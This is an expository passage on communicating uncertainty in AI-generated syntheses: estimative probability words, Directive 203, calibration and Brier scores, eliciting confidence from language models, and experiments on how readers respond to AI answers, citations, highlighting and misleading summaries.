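A reader who has traced "An accident probably caused the explosion" to its source reports still needs to know whether "probably" means, say, 55 percent or 90 percent. Neither figure would show how easily new evidence could change the answer.

### Probability and analytic confidence

If a coin has landed heads in about half of 10,000 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning. A reliable report that one boxer is injured would change the boxing estimate a lot, while another toss would barely change the coin estimate. The probabilities are equal, but analytic confidence should be high for the coin and low for the boxers.

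For the depot, leaving out one original source at a time shows how firm the estimate is. This uses the earlier calculation, in which the news agency and the social media channel only copied the ministry:

| Evidence left out | Odds of a missile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| The ministry's statement and both copies | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| The worker's account | 3 to 4 | 43% |
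| The satellite finding | 3 to 2 | 60% |

Without the satellite finding, a missile becomes the more likely explanation. Confidence in the 27 percent should therefore be low, even if the arithmetic is right.

Probability and confidence are distinct but not fully independent. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU), which trains American intelligence staff, an analyst can reasonably write that one country will "probably" invade another and have moderate confidence in that judgment. But the paper calls it nonsensical to write that the country will "almost certainly" invade and then express low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

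### Kent's table of odds

People can read very different odds into the same phrase. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked the CIA's Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 percent, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

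Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to match 11 phrases to 11 probabilities, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They settled on five. The table sets these beside the seven bands that American agencies use now:

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | Current terms | Current range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
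| – | – | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| – | – | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

Kent's ranges were approximate and left gaps, so no phrase covered a 15 percent chance. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to use it without adjectives such as "serious". The Admiralty Code breaks this rule by placing "possibly true" in the middle of a scale.

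Kent also warned against stacking hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, a reader who multiplied them would take "we believe it likely" to mean only 56 percent. Chatbots often stack hedges too, as in "this may suggest a possible accident".

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that fixed odds gave language a false precision. He accepted one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Wark's survey from the same period, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supports both sides. It found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

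### Directive 203

The seven bands come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must choose their terms from one of two equivalent sets. If they mix the sets, they must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The bands are still in force. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023, and ODNI still listed the directive in April 2026. Two amendments to the directive cover annual training and the office that hears complaints about biased analysis, and neither mentions the bands. One is dated 21 January 2022 but cites a memorandum from August 2022, so the printed date must be wrong.

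By these definitions, a missile strike on the depot is "unlikely". It would still be "unlikely" at the 36 or 43 percent that other assumptions about copying gave earlier, so the word alone hides the differences between these estimates. Kent also noted that calling a serious event "improbable" encourages readers to dismiss it, even though a 30 percent chance of such an event matters a great deal.

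The directive also requires analysts to explain their confidence in the basis for a judgment, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Writing "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" makes it easy for readers to merge the two. NIU traces the rule to complaints from senior officials who found such statements confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements in the president's daily briefing and some other products, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all agencies.

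The directive gives each likelihood term a range but does not define high, moderate or low confidence. NIU found that all agencies emphasized source quality but disagreed about what else to count, such as the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The October 2002 estimate that expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons did not explain its confidence levels either.

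In January 1976, the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history of the effort. It used letters for confidence in the source material, according to NIU, so each judgment had separate marks for its likelihood and for confidence in its sources. The agency later ended the experiment, though some of its reports kept numerical odds.

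### How readers interpret the words

Publishing a table of definitions does little if readers do not look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant.

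The researchers compared each participant's range with the official one:

overlap = width of the shared range ÷ width from the lowest to the highest number in either range

If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent. This measure lowers the score of readers whose range is narrower than the official one, even if it lies entirely inside. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the data using the share of each reader's range that fell within the official range.

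| How readers saw the definitions | Original overlap | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 51% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is on the word | 40% | 60% |
| Numbers in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Putting the numbers in the sentence worked best on both measures. Only 47 percent of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did typically used it for two of the eight statements. The word "unlikely" caused the most disagreement.

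Results for climate reports are worse. The psychologist David Budescu has studied the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "likely" as above 66 percent and "unlikely" as below 33. In one study that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers' average estimates were only 10 points apart, at 54 percent for "likely" and 44 percent for "unlikely". *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, extended the work to 24 countries and 17 languages. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and reports that readers generally take high probabilities as lower than intended, and low ones as higher.

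The panel's open-ended ranges may add to the confusion, since an event with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu (2016) proposed that authors print a range beside each term and narrow it when the data allow, as in "likely (65–75%)". Printing a range also answers part of the poets' objection, because it does not imply more precision than the evidence supports.

Readers have confused likelihood with confidence even when the two were stated separately. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,105 participants in total, 41 of them intelligence analysts. Changing the stated confidence level mainly moved the range readers had in mind up or down, as if "high confidence" meant "more probable", when it should mainly have widened or narrowed that range. The analysts made this mistake too. Most participants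 found numbers more informative than words, but the analysts were about evenly split on which they preferred.

Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added percentages to its reports from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first because percentages suggested scientific measurement, but later accepted them. A synthesis system would avoid this resistance, since ordinary software could add the official range whenever the system wrote "likely". The range would clarify what the word means, but it would not make the estimate accurate.

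### Calibration and the Brier score

A calibration check groups a system's past claims by their stated probability and counts how many in each group were true. The check needs many claims. If a perfectly calibrated system rates 20 independent claims at 70 percent, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them (50 to 90 percent) could easily be true. With 400 such claims, the true share should usually fall between 65 and 75 percent.

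A system can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose that missiles caused 50 of 100 explosions. A system that gives every explosion a 50 percent chance of being a missile strike is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates do not help a reader distinguish missile strikes from other explosions. A second system gives 50 explosions a 90 percent chance, and 45 of those are missile strikes; it gives the other 50 a 10 percent chance, and five of those are. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a reader can use its estimates to separate likely missile strikes from unlikely ones.

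The Brier score measures both qualities together:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The first system scores 0.25 and the second 0.09.

If inspectors establish that the depot fire was an accident, the reader who counted all five reports as independent and put the chance of a missile strike at 77 percent scores 0.77², or about 0.59. The reader who recognized the copies and put it at 27 percent scores 0.27², or about 0.07. If a missile did strike, the scores are about 0.05 and 0.53, and the first reader does better, so one event is not enough to judge whose method is sound.

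Over many events, honest forecasts get the best average score. If a missile strike has a 27 percent chance, forecasting 27 percent gives the best expected score, 0.20. Rounding down to zero gives 0.27, and forecasting 77 percent gives 0.45.

When a forecast uses a word that covers an agreed range of probabilities, its score is also a range. If a forecast called a missile strike "unlikely" and no missile struck, it scores between 0.04 and 0.20, depending on which probability the writer meant. Forecasts that use words without agreed ranges, such as "may", can't be scored.

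### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

Developers have three common ways to get a probability from a language model:

- **Ask for it.** The model writes "80 percent" beside its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and may not have calculated anything.
- **Sample repeated answers.** The developer asks the same question many times, with some randomness, and counts how often each answer appears. If seven of ten answers blame an accident, the figure is 70 percent. The count should group answers by meaning, so that "accident" and "accidental fire" do not look like a disagreement.
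- **Read the token probabilities.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it must answer "missile" or "accident" in one word, the developer can read the probability of each. The method works poorly for sentences. A ten-token sentence in which every token has a 90 percent probability has a total probability of only 35 percent, even if the model would express the same idea every time in other words.

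Earlier work reviewed in *Illusions of Confidence* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that stated figures and token probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that sampling is more reliable but still makes models look more dependable than they are.

A synthesis system also needs to be calibrated on questions where its sources conflict, and a good score on ordinary trivia does not guarantee this. Shao and colleagues got near-perfect results from two models, but the prompts supplied facts about the sources that a real system would have to discover, so the results do not establish that such a system would be calibrated. The overconfidence measure in *DeepTRACE* grades only tone.

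### Consistent answers that give way

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model that gives the same answer repeatedly will keep it when contradicted. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, answered correctly in all 30 samples, which gives a confidence of 100 percent by the sampling method. When they then showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents named him.

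The researchers had made up the other agents' answers, so this tested social pressure, not conflicting documents. The 33.8 percent also looks like an extreme result. The main experiments used a more carefully checked set of questions. In those, unanimous wrong answers reduced the same model's accuracy to about 62 percent on facts where its knowledge was less secure and 81 percent where it was more secure. Accuracy was noticeably higher when one of the six agents was correct.

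Another of their tests is closer to what a synthesis system faces. The model read misleading material attributed to a source such as a blog, an academic paper or a well-known news outlet. Some of it was false, and some was true but irrelevant information about the wrong answer. On questions the model had answered almost perfectly, a single piece of this material reduced accuracy to 75 percent in the less secure group and 85 percent in the more secure one. Asking the model to reconsider raised accuracy to 84 and 90 percent. Telling it to reason step by step before answering lowered accuracy to 59 and 66 percent.

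To identify the secure facts, the researchers asked about eight related questions for each one and calculated:

security score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for the related questions

If a model always gets the main question right but answers one related question correctly 90 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4), so the score is 0.6. Facts with high scores held up better in all four models tested, though they also tended to be better known and easier. The score is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires the correct answers to all the questions, which nobody has yet for a new event such as the depot explosion.

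A model that never changed its answer would also be useless for synthesis, because retrieved documents should change its answer when they contain better information. These experiments always supplied misleading material, so they cannot show whether a model can accept good evidence while rejecting bad evidence. A fair test would include accurate material too. The models were also fairly small, at around 30 billion parameters, and the gap between secure and insecure facts did not clearly narrow in larger versions of one of them.

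### Thirty answers from the same documents

Sampling again with the documents in the prompt would show whether they make a model's answers vary, but not whether the documents are wrong. For example, a system that has read only the ministry's statement and its two copies could blame a missile in all 30 answers to the depot question, even if the statement is wrong.

Once the documents are fixed, the actual cause of the explosion has no further influence on the answers:

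P(30 answers blame a missile | documents, missile) = P(30 answers blame a missile | documents, accident)

The likelihood ratio of the 30 answers is therefore 1. They show how the model interprets these three documents, so if the ministry lied, every answer repeats the lie. A thousand more answers would only measure that interpretation more precisely. Asking the model for a probability or reading the token probabilities has the same limitation, unless the model detects from the text or from what it learned in training that the ministry may be lying.

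Changing the evidence is more informative than repeating the question. A developer could run a new search, or use the removal test for citations, removing each original source together with its copies. Removing all three reports would leave this system with no evidence, which shows that its 30 unanimous answers depended on one ministry. This test would still miss a falsehood that reached several sources separately.

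### Three drafts of the depot judgment

A system that has read all five reports could state its conclusion as a flat assertion:

> An accident caused the depot explosion.

It could hedge:

> An accident may have caused the explosion, although some reports suggest a missile strike.

Or it could give a probability and the grounds for it:

> A missile strike is unlikely (about 27 percent). An accident is the leading explanation, but nothing rules out sabotage. Confidence in the evidence is low. The estimate starts from even odds and treats the ministry and the two outlets that repeated it as one source. It depends heavily on the satellite finding; without that finding, a missile strike would be more likely than not (60 percent). An inspection of the site could change this judgment.

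| What a reader can check | Flat assertion | Vague hedge | Probability with grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it was right, once the cause is known | Yes | No, because "may" fits any cause | Yes, as part of a longer record |
| Brier score for a missile, if none struck | 0 | None | 0.07 |
| Brier score for a missile, if one struck | 1 | None | 0.53 |
| Whether the system counted copies | No | No | Yes |
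| Which evidence matters most | No | No | Yes |
| What would change the answer | No | No | Yes |

The flat assertion can at least be tested, and it gets a perfect score if it is right. The hedge sounds more careful but is the least useful of the three, because no discovery at the site could prove it wrong. It also refers to "some reports" but omits that they all came from the ministry.

The third draft gives no separate number for an accident because the calculation compared a missile with all other causes combined. The remaining 73 percent therefore includes sabotage. Under Directive 203, "An accident probably caused the explosion" would be correct only if sabotage accounted for no more than 18 of those 73 points. None of the five reports helps to estimate sabotage's share.

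The 27 percent also looks more exact than it is, since the likelihood ratios behind it were judgments. Earlier variations on the calculation gave results from 16 to 43 percent. An official who would evacuate a neighboring depot at any risk above 20 percent would evacuate at some values in that range but not at others, so the draft should include the range beside the estimate. The official could then see that the choice depends on how far to trust the ministry, and ask for its record on past claims before deciding.

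## How readers respond to fluent syntheses

An answer about the depot that gives a probability, the reasons for it and its sources helps only readers who notice the warnings and act on them. The familiar format of the Chinese ship report may have discouraged commanders from checking it. Experiments on how people read AI answers can help show whether smooth prose hides uncertainty and which ways of presenting an answer help readers spot mistakes.

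### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, for example because the print stands out from the background or they have seen the statement before. One explanation is that people mistake ease for familiarity, and familiar statements are often true.

The classic experiments on ease of reading used single sentences, often trivia that participants could not be sure about. Ease of reading may matter less in a long answer, because readers can also consider its citations, its hedges and how well it fits what they already know. The effect is also harder to test in long answers. Researchers can change the color of a sentence without changing its meaning, but smoothing a paragraph often changes what it claims. For example, cutting "the ministry says" turns the ministry's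 claim into the writer's own.

The main experiments on AI answers varied their length, hedges, citations or highlighting, but not how smoothly they read. They show how readers respond to common features of a fluent synthesis, but not how much of that response comes from processing fluency. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, which fits the fluency theory poorly because long explanations take more effort to read.

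### How well readers spot wrong answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely answers from three models were to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. The researchers deliberately included questions on which the models' confidence was low, so between 37 and 50 percent of the answers were wrong.

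The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

discrimination = P(a random right answer gets a higher estimate than a random wrong answer)

People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent and perfect judgment 100 percent. The models' token probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 75 to 78 percent. The models therefore had useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

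In a further experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their discrimination was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with no reasons, a difference that could be due to chance.

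Readers gave much lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Smooth prose therefore seems to hide uncertainty mainly when the writer doesn't state it, since readers can seldom work it out from the explanation alone. The hedges in this experiment came at the start of the answer, where readers could hardly miss them, whereas Meta AI's caution about a false story came in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

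Steyvers and colleagues also found that when the hedge happened to match the model's token probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the ordinary explanations. This evidence is promising but indirect, because the researchers selected the matching cases afterward and did not test a group that always saw matched hedges.

Spotting a doubtful answer did not help people find the right one. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves, and 82 percent of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Matched hedges did not improve their choices either. Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the subjects and had only the model's explanation to go on. A reader who doubts an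 answer has a better chance of finding the correct one if they can open the sources.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely too heavily on an AI system, though the effect depended on the exact wording.

### Lower trust and better judgment

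A warning can make readers more skeptical without making them any better at finding mistakes. Suppose that a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and readers decide which to accept. These invented results show how two kinds of warning could differ:

| How the answers appear | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 of 100 |
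| Same warning on every answer | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 64 of 100 |
| Warning on the answers most likely to be wrong | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 of 100 |

Both warnings reduce trust, in that readers accept fewer answers. But the targeted warning improves their judgments, while the general warning makes them worse because readers reject 16 more right answers and only four more wrong ones. Researchers who measure only how much people trust an answer would miss this difference. To compare displays, they need to know which answers were right and which ones readers accepted.

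### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot any ten questions. The chatbot replied in at most three sentences, and people rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. The researchers found these by searching Google after the model had answered, so the model had not used any of them. For some participants, they replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

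Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Random citations reduced trust by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones, so relevance mattered a little. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures imply a gain of only about 0.13 points over no citations. When people checked the random citations, they trusted the replies no more than replies without citations.

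People checked citations in only about 10 percent of the replies that had them. A check meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address, so even this figure overstates how carefully they looked. People who checked gave lower ratings on average, but checking may not have reduced their trust, since people who already doubted a reply had more reason to check it. After checking a random citation, they did not rate the chatbot's later replies any lower.

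Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. Participants read answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated their trust in each on a 7-point scale. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no significant difference to trust.

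This is good evidence that readers can trust bad links as much as good ones, although references had a small effect. Each altered answer had only one bad link, and readers would usually have had to open it to notice the problem. References made people spend about six seconds longer on each question, so some may have looked more closely without finding the errors.

One of the unaltered answers was also wrong. Asked how to fight inflation, Google's system had included ways to fight deflation, such as increasing government spending. Participants still trusted this answer more than the one on gun control, which they trusted least of the nine. The subjects differ too much for a fair comparison, but the low rating for gun control may reflect the subject's controversy more than the answer's accuracy.

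*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) likewise found that people's trust did not always match the quality of answers from retrieval-augmented systems. Naming the sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. When a question was subjective, people largely ignored the sources. They might therefore overlook citations that would show an answer represents only one side.

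### AI answers and ordinary search

An AI answer may still serve readers better than a page of links. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 Americans choose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle in each pair was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The researchers included a Toyota 4Runner in the fifth and last pair because the AI tool tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down.

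| Measure | AI tool | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for each choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Correct choices, last pair | 47% | 93% |

People with the AI tool worked twice as fast and did equally well when its information was right. On the last pair of vehicles, their choices depended almost entirely on the tool's answers. Of the 30 people who asked it a single question, all 23 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong vehicle, and the seven who received a right answer chose correctly. Nobody who saw the wrong measurement asked about it again, although it was strangely small for such a large vehicle.

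Both groups rated their tools similarly for reliability, so the people using the AI tool seem not to have noticed its mistake. They also enjoyed searching more, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 from the group using ordinary search.

How serious this is depends on how often the tool makes mistakes. If one choice in ten were like the last pair, and the two tools did equally well on the rest, AI users would be about 5 percentage points less accurate overall. Many shoppers would accept that loss to halve their search time, but a commander deciding whether to board a ship should not. The quality of the search results matters too. Ordinary search led people to correct measurements in this experiment, but in NPR's test on state propaganda, chatbots failed less often than plain search results.

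A summary can also be less slanted than the articles it replaces. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were less ideological than the original for 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones. About 95 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. These figures don't measure what readers concluded from the summaries. Removing slant can help readers who want the facts, but it can also hide a source's motive from readers trying to judge its reliability.

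### Highlighting doubtful claims

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether colored highlighting would help. They asked 120 people to compare three pairs of vehicles using an AI tool built on GPT-3. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a token probability of 50 percent or less. A second group also saw more probable measurements in green, and a third group saw no colors. The tool usually gave correct measurements for the first two pairs but often made a mistake in its first answer about the third.

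Without highlighting, 26 percent of participants chose the right vehicle in the third pair, compared with 53 percent with red highlighting and 58 percent with both colors. Accuracy on the first two pairs was similar in all three groups, and highlighting did not significantly change how reliable participants thought the tool was.

Highlighting worked because it made people check more when they had good reason to, as the participants' follow-up questions show. Among those whose first query had asked the tool for the whole comparison, without highlighting only 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up question, both when the tool was right and when it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third, where the tool was more often wrong.

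The conditions favored highlighting, however. The researchers had given the tool correct measurements for everything except the first query about the third pair, so its errors tended to have low probabilities and a second query would usually correct them. Even so, more than 40 percent of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle. Highlighting would help less with a depot answer based only on the ministry's statement and its copies, because such an answer could be wrong and still have a high probability.

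Li and Aral also tested highlighting. They marked claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and told participants that orange meant Google had found different content or nothing relevant. In some answers, they also used green for claims with valid references. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, and orange alone lowered it by 0.34 points more than orange and green together.

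People who saw the highlighting spent about five seconds less on each question. The highlighted answers had no links, so readers had no easy way to follow up a warning. Participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' study could ask the tool another question, which may explain why they checked more. A warning is probably more useful when it comes with a next step for the reader.

Some of the lost trust may have been justified, since the orange claims were in dispute. But a claim can be true even if another page contradicts it. In the depot case, a system that marked every disputed claim would mark both "a missile struck the depot" and "an accident caused the explosion". Like ConflictScore, the marks would not show which account to believe.

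Telling readers that AI helped write a text is a more general warning. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested such notices with 40 people, who read news stories with no notice about AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered trust, but both notices made people check the sources more often. A short label on the Chinese ship report might therefore have prompted a check without making commanders distrust every report that used AI. But the sample was small, and news readers may respond differently from military officers.

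### Summaries of disagreement

Few of these experiments showed readers sources that openly disagreed. *First Impressions* (2026) describes one that did, in which Govers and colleagues found that AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarized discussions as balanced. A neat paragraph may make two hostile groups sound as if they are calmly exchanging views, even if it describes each group's position accurately.

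Govers and colleagues also found that people moved toward the majority view when the display showed the percentage of commenters who agreed. This could spread errors caused by circular reporting. A display that read "60 percent of reports blame a missile" would be accurate for the five depot reports, but it would push readers toward a claim that came from one ministry.

Summaries can also change how favorable a source seems. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read positive summaries said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who read the reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users*, the six models tested were mostly small and included GPT-3.5, so newer models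 may distort reviews less. There was also no correct purchase rate to compare these figures with. The experiment does show that a change in emphasis can affect decisions even when readers have no reason to suspect an error.

### When a summary changes what people remember

Readers can check a summary against their own memory only if reading it does not change that memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading summary. People who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly.

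SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a 25-second animated video showing either a stop sign or a yield sign at a junction. One or two days later, they read a summary of the video and then took a test with two choices for each question. The final sample was 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent identified the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those whose summary named the wrong one. Nearly everyone (96.6 percent) remembered whether it was day or night, so people had not forgotten the whole video.

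The researchers edited the misleading summaries to include the wrong sign, so the experiment shows the effect of such an error, not how often AI systems make one. In a separate test, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. However, two short animations and one prompt are too few to estimate a general error rate.

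How much the participants' memories changed is also uncertain. Guessing would give 50 percent correct, which is close enough to 44.8 percent that many people may have become unsure and guessed. Others may have remembered the right sign but trusted the summary more than themselves. The accurate summary may also have refreshed people's memories. If so, the 39-point gap exaggerates the harm compared with reading no summary. Guessing or trusting the summary over memory would still be a problem for a witness or an analyst who has to report what they saw.

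Knowing that an AI wrote the summary is unlikely to solve this problem. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian outlet Medical Insider, reports a similar effect whether people thought an AI or a person had written it.

Each person in the experiment saw one video and read one summary, so the only conflict was between the summary and the person's own memory, not between sources. The experiment still suggests a risk for someone who reads the depot reports and then an AI synthesis of them. If the synthesis describes the worker as seeing a missile, the reader might later remember the worker's report that way. Reopening the saved report would be safer than relying on memory.

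### Comparing the displays

The experiments used different tasks and scales, so their effect sizes cannot be ranked directly. They do show which displays have evidence of improving judgment, and which have only been shown to change trust:

| Display | Source | Effect on trust | Effect on telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer explanations | Steyvers and colleagues | Raised it | No improvement |
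| Hedges that match the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | Lowered it when the model was unsure | Improved, in a calculation made afterward |
| Citations | Ding and colleagues | Raised it slightly | Not measured |
| Highlighting of disputed claims | Li and Aral | Lowered it | Not measured |
| Highlighting of improbable measurements | Spatharioti and colleagues | No significant change | Correct choices on the hard pair roughly doubled |
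| Notices about AI use | *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* | Detailed notices lowered it | Not measured, but people checked sources more |

The evidence is strongest for highlighting improbable measurements, which people used to make better decisions. Weaker evidence suggests that hedges matched to the model's confidence also help. Both kinds of warning depended on how likely the model was to be wrong about that particular answer. Readers need citations to check a claim, but the presence of a citation is a poor reason to believe it.

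Most of the participants were members of the public. Professional analysts may read AI answers more carefully, although those in Irwin and Mandel's experiments misread confidence levels much as other readers did.

Some newer experiments are better designed to measure judgment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave each participant eight answers, four of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Some people saw only reasons to accept an answer, while others saw reasons for and against it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) made about 30 percent of its answers wrong and gave people the full document, three relevant passages or an AI-written explanation to help them judge.

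A developer could test displays for the depot answer in the same way, using past explosions whose causes investigators have established. One group of readers would see the three most relevant passages, another the AI's argument, and a third the evidence on both sides. The developer would then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. Some of the wrong answers should come from several copies of one false report, because a display that helps people catch a misread measurement may not help them notice that all the sources repeat the same ministry's claim.
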